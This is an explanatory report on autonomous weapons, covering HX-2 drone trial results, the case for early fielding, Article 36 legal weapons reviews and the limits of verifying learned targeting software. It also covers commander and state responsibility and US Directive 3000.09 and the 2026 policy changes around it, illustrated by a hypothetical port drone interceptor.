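Militarnyi's *WELT* cites the German newspaper Welt for the first figure, and UNIAN's *Україна призупинила замовлення німецьких дронів HX-2 після проблем на фронті* cites Bloomberg for the launch figure. Neither country's defence ministry confirmed the document behind the launch figure, according to Forsal's *Niemiecki startup pod ścianą. Nowy dron oblał testy w Ukrainie*. But Bloomberg also spoke to five people familiar with the trials. The soldiers gave their estimate to a Ukrainian state-owned outlet, according to DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*. Helsing disputes the critical reports and says the unit that tested the drone at the front asked for over 1,000 more.

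The launch rate and the hit rate may be percentages of different totals. If a quarter of the drones took off and 36 per cent of those hit a target, then 9 per cent of the drones brought to the front line hit a target. If the 14 cases already included failed launches, the figure is 36 per cent. The published reports don't show which is right.

The drone's launch catapult had mechanical problems, jamming broke the link to the operator, the video was unstable, and operators found the touch controls awkward. Of the reported faults, only the drone's limited ability to acquire targets suggests a problem with the recognition software, and Bloomberg reported that some of the AI components were missing during the 2025 trials. The low figures are therefore mainly evidence about the whole weapon, and only weak evidence of how well its learned parts work.

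The drone's best reported result is from the exercise in Lithuania, where it struck 15 of 17 targets. RazomUA's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania* reports that the exercise took place under active jamming, and Army Recognition adds that the organisers collected data in a standard way for more than 20 systems. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 5 in 14 and 15 in 17. The drone may have improved in between, or the exercise may have been easier than the front. *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Ukrainian demand for the HX-2 LT was growing by October 2026. This is consistent with an improvement, but armies also buy imperfect weapons when they have few alternatives.

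All five figures concern effectiveness, and none measures how often the drone attacked something its operator hadn't intended. Readers can't infer that from a high hit rate if the testers recorded only whether the drone struck its assigned target.

### Fielding early and learning from use

Supporters of early fielding argue that a test range can't reproduce wartime conditions. Anduril says that early in the war in Ukraine, Russian jamming left many drones with hit rates of 10 to 15 per cent, and that its own Altius and Ghost drones also struggled. The company sent engineers to work beside Ukrainian units, watched the drones fail and redesigned the Ghost as the Ghost X. It says the new version met tougher standards in Ukraine and in American jamming tests. It argues that a weapon that is 85 per cent right and available today is far better than a perfect one that arrives too late.

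Deploying a less effective interceptor now can stop more drones than waiting for a better one. Suppose 20 attack drones a month fly at a port that has no other defence. An interceptor that stops 85 per cent of them stops 17 a month. If the port instead waits a year for a version that stops 95 per cent, it misses 204 interceptions during that year. The better version then stops 19 a month, two more than the early one, so it takes eight and a half years to make up the loss. The early version could also improve during the year.

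Madeline Hart, who wrote a book with the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, argues more narrowly for testing weapons until they fail, because an explosion on the range is better than one in battle. This is a persuasive case for harsher tests before weapons are fielded, but it doesn't justify testing them in battle.

The 85 per cent figure also doesn't measure what happens the rest of the time. If the port interceptor only misses the other three attack drones each month, the port is no worse off than without it. But if it also hits a ferry once a year, the calculation left out the harm that came with those 204 interceptions.

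Combat data are a poor guide to how often these weapons miss or hit the wrong target. An attack drone usually destroys itself and its recordings, and one that loses its link may leave no record. Suppose 100 drones attack and 50 hit. If crews have video of 90 per cent of the hits but only 30 per cent of the misses, they record 45 hits and 15 misses, so the hit rate appears to be 75 per cent instead of 50. The data can also be skewed because units choose when to launch and makers choose which videos to publish. If a drone mistakes a civilian van for a military truck, the unit may record a successful strike on a vehicle. Developers who retrain the network on that record would teach it to repeat the error.

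Engineers bear most of the risk on a test range and can clear everyone else away, but in war much of the risk falls on people who never agreed to take part, such as the three civilians killed near the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Supporters can answer that delay also kills bystanders, because attack drones that nobody stops hit homes. That argument is stronger for an interceptor over a port than for a drone that searches a town for vehicles, and in both cases someone has to count the harm from both use and delay.

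Developers can gain some experience from real use without this risk by running the software in shadow mode. At the port, the classifier and target rule would process live radar tracks and record which aircraft they would have selected for attack, while people made the actual decisions. If 3,000 independent helicopter tracks passed without a mistaken selection, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the rate of mistaken selections for helicopters like those. Shadow mode can't test the steering, because the interceptor doesn't pursue anything, and it is unlikely to reveal tricks that an enemy is saving for a real attack.

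## Reviewing whether the weapon is lawful

Before a state fields the port interceptor, its lawyers have to carry out a weapons review to decide whether the state could use it lawfully. Proofs, hazard analyses and test results are evidence for that review, but they don't settle the legal question. An interceptor that never missed would still be unlawful if it carried poison gas, and a fairly inaccurate one might be lawful over an empty stretch of sea.

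### Article 36 and the states outside it

The duty to review weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. When a party to the Protocol studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether using the weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), a handbook from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that this duty also covers weapons bought ready-made. The buyer can't rely on the maker's assurances or on another state's review.

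More than 170 states belong to the Protocol, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 article reporting that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. Others may do so without announcing it.

The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol but still review their weapons. The United States began formal reviews in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. It conducts them as a matter of policy and has said that it doesn't regard Article 36 as customary law, the rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Israel calls reviews the best way for a state to make sure it uses only lawful weapons, but it doesn't call them a customary duty either.

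Lawyers disagree about whether such states must still review weapons. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) says Article 36 merely codifies a customary duty to carry out legal rules in good faith. Buchan doubts that Article 36 is customary law, partly because so few parties seem to comply with it. He relies instead on the duty in the Geneva Conventions to "respect and to ensure respect" for IHL, which he thinks requires every state to review a weapon before fielding it. That duty is narrower than Article 36, because it covers only IHL and doesn't apply while a weapon is still under study. A state bound only by that duty could put off its first review of the interceptor until the software was finished, when changes would cost the most.

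Article 36 doesn't specify who carries out the review. Some states have a standing committee, while others give the task to one official. The reviewer needs engineers who can explain the test results. Buchan doubts that a commander and legal adviser in the field would have enough technical knowledge about software like the interceptor's. States usually keep a review's results confidential, so outsiders rarely know how thorough it was.

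### The weapon and the attack

A weapon that passes review can still be used in an unlawful attack. *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, quotes an American statement that describes two stages. Lawyers first examine whether the law of war would prohibit any use of a new weapon, then review specific operations that use it.

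The first stage can rule out only weapons that no one could use lawfully, or particular uses of a weapon. A rifle passes, even though a soldier could murder a civilian with it. The second stage depends on facts that the reviewer can't know in advance. For example, before shooting down an attack drone over a crowded ferry, a commander has to consider where the wreckage would fall, which a reviewer who approved the weapon two years earlier couldn't have known.

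An autonomous weapon makes this division harder to keep, because the commander activates it before anyone knows exactly what it will attack. Once the commander activates the port's interceptor for the night, no human weighs each engagement separately. The commander's legal judgement must therefore cover every engagement likely to follow, and it depends more on the reviewer's account of how the interceptor behaves.

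### The order of a review

The reviewer starts with the weapon's intended use. For the interceptor, this might be destroying attack drones over the harbour during an air raid. Reviewers examine the normal or expected use of a weapon and don't have to consider every possible misuse. They should still consider an enemy's jamming and decoys, because these aren't misuse by the port and anyone planning for a war should expect them.

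The reviewer must also decide which parts count as the weapon. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air-defence system as a single weapon system, because an unbroken chain runs from identifying a missile to intercepting it. By the same reasoning, a review of the interceptor would have to cover the radar, classifier and target rule as well as the aircraft. A state that reviewed only the airframe and warhead would miss the parts most likely to cause an unlawful attack.

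The reviewer next checks the bans on specific weapons, such as poison and blinding lasers. The interceptor uses neither. The reviewer then applies the general rules against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are indiscriminate by nature. Under Article 51 of the Protocol, a weapon is indiscriminate if its users can't direct it at a specific military objective, or if they can't limit its effects as the Protocol requires. A balloon bomb drifting on the wind would fail the first test, and a contagious disease would fail the second. The interceptor would fail the first if its classifier did no better than chance at telling attack drones from helicopters.

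If the weapon isn't indiscriminate by nature, the reviewer considers its foreseeable effects in the places where the state plans to use it. The interceptor's effects include the intended hit, falling wreckage and its own crashes. Commanders normally apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions case by case, but Lawand thinks reviewers should check whether a weapon could be used in compliance with them in foreseeable situations.

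The reviewer can approve the weapon with conditions, which the military then writes into its operating procedures. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed in good weather, but poorly at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist that limits the vehicle's use to low speed and good weather. For the interceptor, the conditions might be closed airspace, a supervisor on duty, winds below 15 m/s and no activation within 200 m of a ferry.

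The last step, testing the weapon against the Martens clause, is disputed. The clause dates from 1899 and places people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers the case. Lawand recommends this step for new weapons. Buchan thinks state practice supports using the clause only to interpret other rules. He notes that if it were an independent test, it could severely restrict weapons that choose human targets. It would have less effect on an interceptor that attacks uncrewed aircraft.

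### Evidence for each rule

Lawand lists the accuracy and failure rate of a weapon's targeting mechanism among the facts that a reviewer should examine, together with the area it covers and whether users can control its effects in time and space. Her guide predates modern neural networks, but most of the list carries over. Each legal rule needs different evidence, and some questions about the interceptor remain open even after good engineering work:

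| Legal rule | Evidence on the interceptor | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Users can direct the weapon at a military objective | Classification errors for each kind of aircraft | Errors with unfamiliar or disguised aircraft |
| Users can limit its effects | Range, battery life, proof of the corridor monitor, tests of falling wreckage | Effects of a false position signal |
| Proportionality | Estimates of wreckage over ships and docks | How much harm the military gain can justify |
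| Precautions | Tests of the abort command and of what supervisors can see | Whether a supervisor would notice a rare mistake |

The rule on unnecessary suffering needs data on the warhead and on injuries, which has little to do with the software.

The unknowns have different causes. The right balance between harm and military gain is a value judgement, so more testing wouldn't settle it. Errors with disguised aircraft are a verification gap. How the classifier would label a given disguise is a matter of fact, but the reviewer can't list every disguise an enemy might try.

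Buchan also objects to black-box software, whose developers can't always explain its outputs. He argues that without a technical explanation, a good test record "may be more luck than judgement". "Luck" is too strong if the record is long, because a classifier is very unlikely to label 3,000 helicopters correctly by chance. But it might be relying on something that happened to accompany helicopters during the tests, such as their usual altitude. An explanation would help the reviewer predict when the classifier will become unreliable.

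### What a 1 per cent error rate means

Reviewers can also misread the figures they do have. Suppose the radar records 1,000 tracks in a day, of which 20 are attack drones. The classifier detects 99 per cent of attack drones and mislabels 1 per cent of other objects as attack drones. On average it nominates 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 attack drones and 0.01 × 980 = 9.8 other objects for attack, so about a third of the objects it nominates are not attack drones.

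In general, if a fraction $q$ of tracks are attack drones, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the share of nominations that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-q)\,f}{(1-q)\,f + q\,d}$$

Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent reduces this share to about 5 per cent. The share also depends on how many attack drones are in the air:

| Attack drones per 1,000 tracks | Wrong nominations, 1% false alarms | Wrong nominations, 0.1% false alarms |
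|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 34% |
| 20 | 33% | 5% |
| 200 | 4% | 0.4% |

The same classifier's nominations are therefore much less trustworthy on a quiet day than in a large raid, which is a reason to activate the interceptor only after a warning of an attack. Results from a test range can mislead a reviewer for the same reason. If half the objects on the range are attack drones, only about one in 100 nominations by a classifier with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate will be wrong.

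A wrong nomination isn't always a violation of the law. Suppose the 980 other tracks are 900 birds, 70 harmless drones and 10 helicopters. If the classifier mislabels 1 per cent of each, it nominates nine birds a day and one helicopter every ten days. Firing at birds wastes interceptors, but firing at a helicopter could be a disaster. The classifier would have the same overall error rate if it labelled every bird and harmless drone correctly but mislabelled nearly all the helicopters. The reviewer therefore needs a separate error rate for helicopters and the number of helicopters in the tests.

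### Whether the law sets a number

IHL has no general rule about how often a weapon may attack the wrong target. Lawand asks reviewers to consider failure rates but doesn't say what rate is acceptable, and neither does Buchan. The Protocol uses inexact words such as "feasible", "expected" and "excessive". It requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt, but doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. The United Kingdom, on joining the Protocol in 1998, declared that only "substantial doubt" would count, which is no more exact.

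The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia once used a fixed distance to help judge whether shelling was lawful, when it tried the Croatian general Ante Gotovina over the shelling of towns in August 1995. The trial judges generally treated a shell that landed within 200 m of a military target as consistent with an attack on that target, and shells that landed farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack. In 2012 the appeal judges agreed unanimously that the evidence didn't support the 200 m figure, and they didn't replace it with another distance. They overturned the convictions by three votes to two.

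States can set numerical limits on weapon failures in law. Under the 1996 rules on landmines, anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must be designed so that no more than 10 per cent fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. These limits suit mines because the failure is easy to define and count. No comparable treaty limit exists for a classifier's mistakes.

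The lack of a threshold doesn't make every error rate lawful. Mistakenly attacking one helicopter every ten days would be very hard to defend, especially if the port could close its airspace. A rate of one in a million tracks might be acceptable during raids that would otherwise kill many people. The reviewer can still set a number as a condition of approval, such as a maximum error rate for helicopters. This gives engineers something to test against, but choosing the number is still a judgement about acceptable harm, and the reviewer should give reasons for it.

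### Whether unverifiable means unlawful

There is a more sweeping argument, that behaviour nobody can verify can't be lawful. It has four premises:

1. States may use only weapons that they can direct at military objectives and whose effects they can limit.
2. Nobody can do either without foreseeing what the weapon will do.
3. Nobody can foresee what a weapon with learned software will do without verifying that software.
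4. No current method fully verifies such software against an enemy who is trying to defeat it.

If all four are true, no state may use such a weapon.

The argument is most persuasive when it concerns foresight rather than mathematical proof. A commander who has no idea what the weapon might attack can't estimate the expected civilian harm, so she can't judge proportionality or take precautions against that harm. An article published by the ICRC (2019) concludes that an AI weapon beyond human control would be "unlawful by its very nature". It points out that the duties in IHL fall on the people who plan and carry out attacks, who therefore can't leave compliance to the machine. A draft clause from the Geneva talks similarly concerns weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit.

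The usual reply is that the law requires reasonable care, not certainty. The rule on precautions requires only feasible steps, and armies have always used soldiers and artillery without proof of how they would perform. The American military lawyer Alan Schuller has proposed a standard of reasonable predictability, under which a state may use an autonomous weapon if it can reasonably predict that the weapon will comply with IHL. The law professor Peter Margulies has proposed "dynamic diligence", which would require commanders to keep assessing the weapon and adjusting its limits while using it. *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2020) discusses both proposals and argues that learning weapons may comply better with IHL if humans don't have to approve their actions in advance.

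Defenders add that restrictions on place, time and targets can compensate for what is unknown about the software. In the port example, the worst case is a classifier that mislabels every helicopter. If ten of every 1,000 tracks are helicopters, it would nominate all ten. If closing the airspace keeps out 99 per cent of helicopters, the number falls to one in every 10,000 tracks. A classifier that mislabels 1 per cent of helicopters would produce the same rate in open airspace. The reviewer can calculate the reduced rate without verifying anything about the classifier.

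The first premise is true because it restates Article 51. The second is true if "foreseeing" means knowing the range of likely effects, but not if it means predicting each action, since no gunner knows exactly where the next shell will land. The fourth is true, although engineers can prove some narrow properties, such as keeping out of the corridor.

The third premise is false, because a reviewer can learn a good deal about a weapon's effects from its battery, its warhead, a separate monitor and the place where it operates. The argument therefore doesn't show that every weapon with learned software is unlawful.

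The argument comes much closer to succeeding against a drone sent to search a town for enemy soldiers, because the third premise is nearly true of such a weapon. The drone's users can limit how far it flies and for how long, but they can't remove the civilians. Whom it kills depends mainly on its recognition software, so evidence about that software is almost the only basis for predicting the harm. Confining the drone to a few streets would put fewer civilians at risk, but it wouldn't mean that anyone had directed it at a military objective.

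The argument is also right that the reviewer can't treat ignorance as a reason to approve. Article 36 requires the state to "determine" whether it could use the weapon lawfully, and Lawand finds it hard to justify acquiring a weapon without a favourable determination. Buchan would require the technical experts to show that the system is predictable, explainable and secure. If they can't, he suggests that the reviewer limit the system to defensive use, stable surroundings or constant human control, and reject it if these limits don't work. Explainability seems too strict as a separate requirement, since wide margins and a closed airspace can protect people from a network that nobody can explain. Otherwise this burden of proof is sensible, because the developers have data that civilians near the port lack.

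The interceptor could probably pass review if the airspace were closed, the monitor worked and the area of use were limited. In open airspace, the reviewer would have to rely on the classifier to recognise stray helicopters, including ones that an enemy had imitated. The reviewer might then not know whether the interceptor would pass, and the state shouldn't approve that use until it has better evidence.

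### Changes after the review

A conventional shell stays much the same after its review, but developers may retrain the interceptor's classifier every month. Buchan thinks the law requires a new review only after a material change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel wouldn't count, but adapting passive network-defence software to attack an enemy's network would. He disagrees with proposals to review AI weapons continuously, but Australia's official guide extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life.

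A test based on what a weapon is for can miss important changes made by retraining. The new classifier still labels radar tracks, but every coefficient may be different. Suppose retraining halves the overall false-alarm rate but makes the classifier mislabel one new model of helicopter. The weapon's purpose hasn't changed, but it could now kill civilians at the port by mistaking their helicopter for a threat. A reviewer should treat that as a material change, but can only discover it by testing the new version.

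A full legal review of every update would be slow, and the delay can lead to deaths if the update fixes a dangerous fault. The reviewer could instead approve a set of tests along with the original weapon. Engineers would run the tests on each new version, and the lawyers would review the weapon again if a result fell outside the approved limits or if the interceptor got a new task. The tests would need to include some examples that the developers had never seen, because the developers might otherwise train the classifier to pass the tests.

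The weapon can also become unlawful without any update. Lawand recommends a new review when evidence emerges about how a weapon performs in use, and she and Buchan say states should review a weapon again when their legal obligations change. A near miss with a new, quieter helicopter would be a reason to reopen the interceptor's review even if nobody had changed its software. An ICRC blog post recommends that states monitor AI weapons as well as test them. Without monitoring, the reviewer might never learn of the near miss.

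Software that keeps learning during operations is harder to review. If 12 interceptors each update their software once a day, the port has 360 new versions after 30 days, and the reviewer has examined none of them. Some lawyers propose repeated reviews in the field, but each review would cover a version that is about to change again. An enemy could also train the interceptors to behave wrongly by sending them misleading targets.

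Some kinds of adaptation are riskier than others. An interceptor might estimate its own braking rate during flight, provided its proof covers every value the estimate could take, and the reviewer would then approve the whole range at once. But no one can state a similar range for everything a classifier might learn about helicopters, so it is safer to record data during operations, retrain the classifier at a base and test the new version before release.

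### What a commander must know

If the interceptor shoots down a helicopter, a court might have to decide whether a person committed a crime. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, describes the worry that there is an "accountability gap" because criminal law generally requires a guilty state of mind and a machine has none. It replies that a human still chose to activate the weapon and may be a better candidate for blame, but acknowledges that blaming this person for the weapon's unpredictable behaviour could seem unfair.

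Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, examines command responsibility, the rule that can make commanders criminally responsible for violations by their subordinates. In his account, the commander must have had information warning of the type of violation that occurred, and then failed to take reasonable steps against it. Knowing that some violation was foreseeable isn't enough. He imagines an autonomous weapon that mistakes a house in Sana'a for a sniper's nest and kills ten civilians. A general, a major and a lieutenant had all used the same model before without incident, and it is hard to say which of them should have known.

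Scherer argues that an officer would need both "type training" in how the model works and "unit familiarity" with what a particular machine has learned in earlier combat. Unit familiarity is needed only because the weapon he describes learns in the field. If every interceptor runs the same fixed software, its officers need to know the version's conditions and recent failures, which is much more manageable.

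Command responsibility also fits machines poorly, because it normally applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. Treating the person who activates the weapon as the attacker is more direct. The Protocol makes it a serious crime to wilfully launch an indiscriminate attack, knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. In a case about attacks on civilians, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that "wilfully" covers recklessness but not negligence.

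Under these rules, a commander's fault depends on what she knew from the review and later reports. If the approval requires a closed airspace and she knowingly activates the interceptor among civil helicopters, a prosecutor has a strong case. The same is true if she learns that the interceptor has twice chased helicopters and keeps using it unchanged. But if she follows every condition and an unknown fault causes the attack, she has probably committed no crime. Investigators should then ask whether the developers hid a failed test or the reviewer ignored one, and if neither happened, it is possible that no one committed a crime.

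The verification gap therefore makes criminal responsibility harder to establish, because no one had notice of a fault that nobody could find. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues, about civil liability for AI agents in general, that a kind of harm can be foreseeable even if the precise way it happens isn't, so a user can't escape liability by pointing to the software's unpredictability. This is a persuasive reason to make someone pay compensation but a much weaker reason to imprison them. Every commander knows that learned software can fail unexpectedly, but they also know that shells sometimes go astray, and that knowledge alone doesn't make firing them a crime.

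Good records can narrow the gap. A written record of a weapon's conditions of use and known failures gives commanders notice, and the Protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to them, according to an ICRC page on Article 36. But a state that records less leaves less evidence against its own officers, so outsiders have reason to be wary of a weapon with sparse records.

### What remains of state responsibility

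A state can be responsible for a violation even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Under the Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and may have to pay compensation. The state can't avoid responsibility by blaming the interceptor's software, because its own forces activated the weapon.

This solves only part of the problem. *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain* (2025), published by HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, says that unpredictable and unexplainable AI makes it harder to determine international legal responsibility. Showing that the state broke a rule is usually the hardest part. Since the law requires only feasible precautions, a state may argue that its forces took reasonable care, made an honest mistake and broke no rule. In the interceptor case, the injured side would have to show, for example, that the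 port could have closed its airspace or run tests with more helicopters.

States sometimes compensate victims without resolving whether an attack was lawful. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States expressed regret. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranian victims without accepting legal liability, and no court ruled on the question.

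Article 36 is a more definite ground for responsibility, because a party that fields the interceptor without a review breaks the Protocol even if the interceptor never harms anyone. Proving that a review was careless is harder. Other parties can ask how a state conducts its reviews, but Lawand notes that the state has no obligation to share its findings.

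## National approval and technical standards

Even after a favourable legal review, an official must decide whether the port interceptor's remaining risks are worth taking before it can enter service. Most published detail about how governments make that decision for autonomous weapons comes from the United States.

### Two senior reviews

The Department of Defense sets its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive is an internal order, so the Department can change it without Congress. It covers lethal and non-lethal force but leaves out cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

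Its best-known requirement is that weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. At the port, a commander could exercise judgment in deciding to activate the interceptor for the night, and a supervisor could exercise it while watching the screen. An approver has to turn the phrase into answerable questions, such as what the commander knew about helicopter traffic that night and how many seconds the supervisor has to stop an attack.

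Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They have to verify different things each time:

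| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design has the features people need to exercise it | Demonstrations show that people can exercise it |
| Risk to others | The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | Not listed separately |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes |
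| Testing | Plans cover realistic conditions and enemy action | Tests have assessed performance under those conditions |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Fielding means any operational use, even of a prototype. The port would need the second review to use an experimental interceptor in a real raid, even if it called that use an experiment.

Before the weapon is fielded, the officials must also see proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The requirement is sensible if the interceptor starts chasing a new model of helicopter, for example, but a quick correction also puts a less tested controller into the air.

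### The testing rules in Section 3

Section 3 of the directive sets out the testing duties, which apply however the Department buys the weapon. Developers must verify and validate hardware and software, test them realistically against "adaptive adversaries", and analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour, which nobody designed and which appears only when the parts work together. If the weapon contains AI, they must show that it is robust "according to design requirements". This test is only as demanding as those requirements, so if the interceptor's requirements never mention helicopters outside the corridor, the interceptor can pass without anyone having checked how it responds to them.

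After the first operational tests, developers must check that later changes haven't degraded critical safety features. They also have to identify any new "operating state" and test it. An operating state is a variable or list of variables describing the system's status, and a state transition matrix shows which states can follow which. For the interceptor, a simple version might be:

| From | Can change to |
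|---|---|
| Hovering | Pursuing, landing |
| Pursuing | Attacking, breaking off |
| Attacking | Breaking off |
| Breaking off | Hovering, landing |

A table that lists a weapon's states as modes, such as pursuit, suits hand-written software, because a programmer who adds a mode knows that she has added one. Retraining an interceptor's neural network leaves the table unchanged, but the interceptor may then fly quite differently during pursuit. Testers could instead define states by position and speed, but every flight would then pass through too many states to test each one. They therefore have to repeat the important flights after retraining, even if the table hasn't changed.

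The directive does not set a number for acceptable risk. It requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons, but none appear to be public. The same official oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for all non-AI parts. For the AI, the comparable task is to write testable requirements for the Department's ethical principles, one of which is that AI should be reliable. An approver could therefore receive an exact requirement for an interceptor's brakes but only a general principle for its classifier.

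### How the interceptor could escape senior review

The port interceptor might not need either senior review. The Department exempts an autonomous weapon if it meets all these conditions:

- An operator supervises it and can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.
- Its intended targets are materiel, which means equipment and not people.
- Its job is local defence against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for slower methods.
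- It defends an installation or vehicle with people in it.

A military port with staff on site would probably qualify, as would an interceptor based elsewhere that defends the port over a network. Officials must record before development, and again before fielding, that the weapon's intended use falls within the exemption. The testing duties, legal review and safety analysis under the military standard MIL-STD-882E still apply.

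The exemption depends on how the Department intends to use the weapon. Suppose one interceptor mislabels 1 per cent of helicopters as attack drones and another mislabels 0.01 per cent. Both are exempt if they are intended only to defend the port against drones. If the Department also intends to use the second to attack the crews who launch the drones, the second needs both reviews, while the first remains exempt despite its higher error rate.

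There are good reasons to treat defensive weapons differently. Ships have carried automatic guns for decades, attack drones have nobody aboard, and a commander can know the area around a fixed base well. But the exemption describes much the same job that Patriot batteries were doing when they shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

Supervision is also weakest in the large attacks that justify the exemption. If 30 drones approach together from 100 seconds away and the supervisor needs five seconds to check each track, he can check 20 and the other ten go unchecked. An approver should therefore ask for a trial of the supervisor's performance in a large raid before accepting that the interceptor is "operator-supervised".

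### Later changes and waivers

A modified weapon needs new senior reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Nobody has defined how large a change must be to require new reviews, so the first approvers should write down what their approval covers. For example, they could approve any retrained classifier that passes a fixed set of helicopter tests.

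This rule concerns modified versions, and a threat can change without any modification to the interceptor, for example if the port's enemy learns to disguise its drones as helicopters. The monitoring rules might then require more testing, but it isn't clear that anyone would have to repeat the senior review. A commander who wants to use an exempt interceptor for another purpose, such as hunting launch crews inland, does need specific approval first.

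The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, but the testing duties in Section 3 still apply. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an enacted law cited here from AGORA's unofficial copy, requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, and may have a classified annex. The law doesn't require the same notice when officials decide that a weapon is exempt, which is the more likely course for the interceptor.

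### Fewer people to check the tests

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation heads an office that Congress created in 1983 to judge tests independently of the people who buy and build weapons. Under the directive, the director oversees the test standards for autonomous weapons, evaluates whether the weapons the office supervises have met them, and decides which data the programmes collect after the first operational tests.

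In May 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 staff, about half its previous size, saying some of its work was redundant. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. Testing would continue, because the military services have their own test organisations. But those organisations belong to the services that want the weapons, and a smaller central office will have less time to question their results.

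Staff who understand the Department's tenets for responsible AI are also scarce. KJZZ reports that the division that teaches them had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, and officials on four of them said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. The tenets come from a memo and don't bind programmes as a formal instruction would.

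A new military command may take over some of the testing. In September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, to begin work by October 2027. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one existing task force already handles operational testing, training and deployment, and a Senate proposal would give a similar command authority over its own operational tests. Testing close to the users should find practical faults sooner, but the weapons would be judged by an organisation whose purpose is to field them quickly.

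### The rewrite that President Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. By early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

The administration has described its aims only in general terms. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI and for fielded systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". An approver could use those words to justify either stricter or looser tests. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026), an alert from an American law firm, suggests the update could bring a major change in autonomous weapons policy.

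Hegseth's instructions on counter-drone weapons, which are much like the port interceptor, give a better idea of where policy is heading. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, in a memo dated 5 November, he told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a joint task force. Legal reviews still go to the Department's general counsel, now through the task force's legal adviser. The corrected memo also dropped a sentence about coordinating a fielding review with a deputy general counsel.

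Recording the risk of delay is reasonable, because a drone that nobody stops can also kill people. But an official who asks for another month of helicopter tests now creates a record that may count against her. If approving too early creates no similar record until something goes wrong, she has an incentive to approve. She can partly correct this by recording both the risk of waiting and the error rate that the existing tests can't rule out.

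### What Congress has proposed

The Senate and the House of Representatives have both drafted rules on autonomous weapons for the 2027 defence act. The Senate committee's version largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee's version would turn much of the Pentagon's directive into law, so a Secretary could not rewrite those parts alone. According to Liang, the House version would require the Pentagon to update the directive but let it decide more of the content.

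The Coons–Reed bill differs from the directive in several ways that would affect an approver:

| | Directive 3000.09 | Coons–Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before fielding | Three senior officials | One under secretary, who consults the vice chairman |
| Earliest review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| How long approval lasts | No expiry date | Three years |
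| Risk categories | None | Two, for low risk and for moderate or high risk |

The three-year limit would help with a weapon like the interceptor, because the surroundings and the enemy change even if the software doesn't. Giving the decision mainly to one under secretary would speed it up, but would also remove the other senior approvers from a decision about weapons whose research that under secretary oversees.

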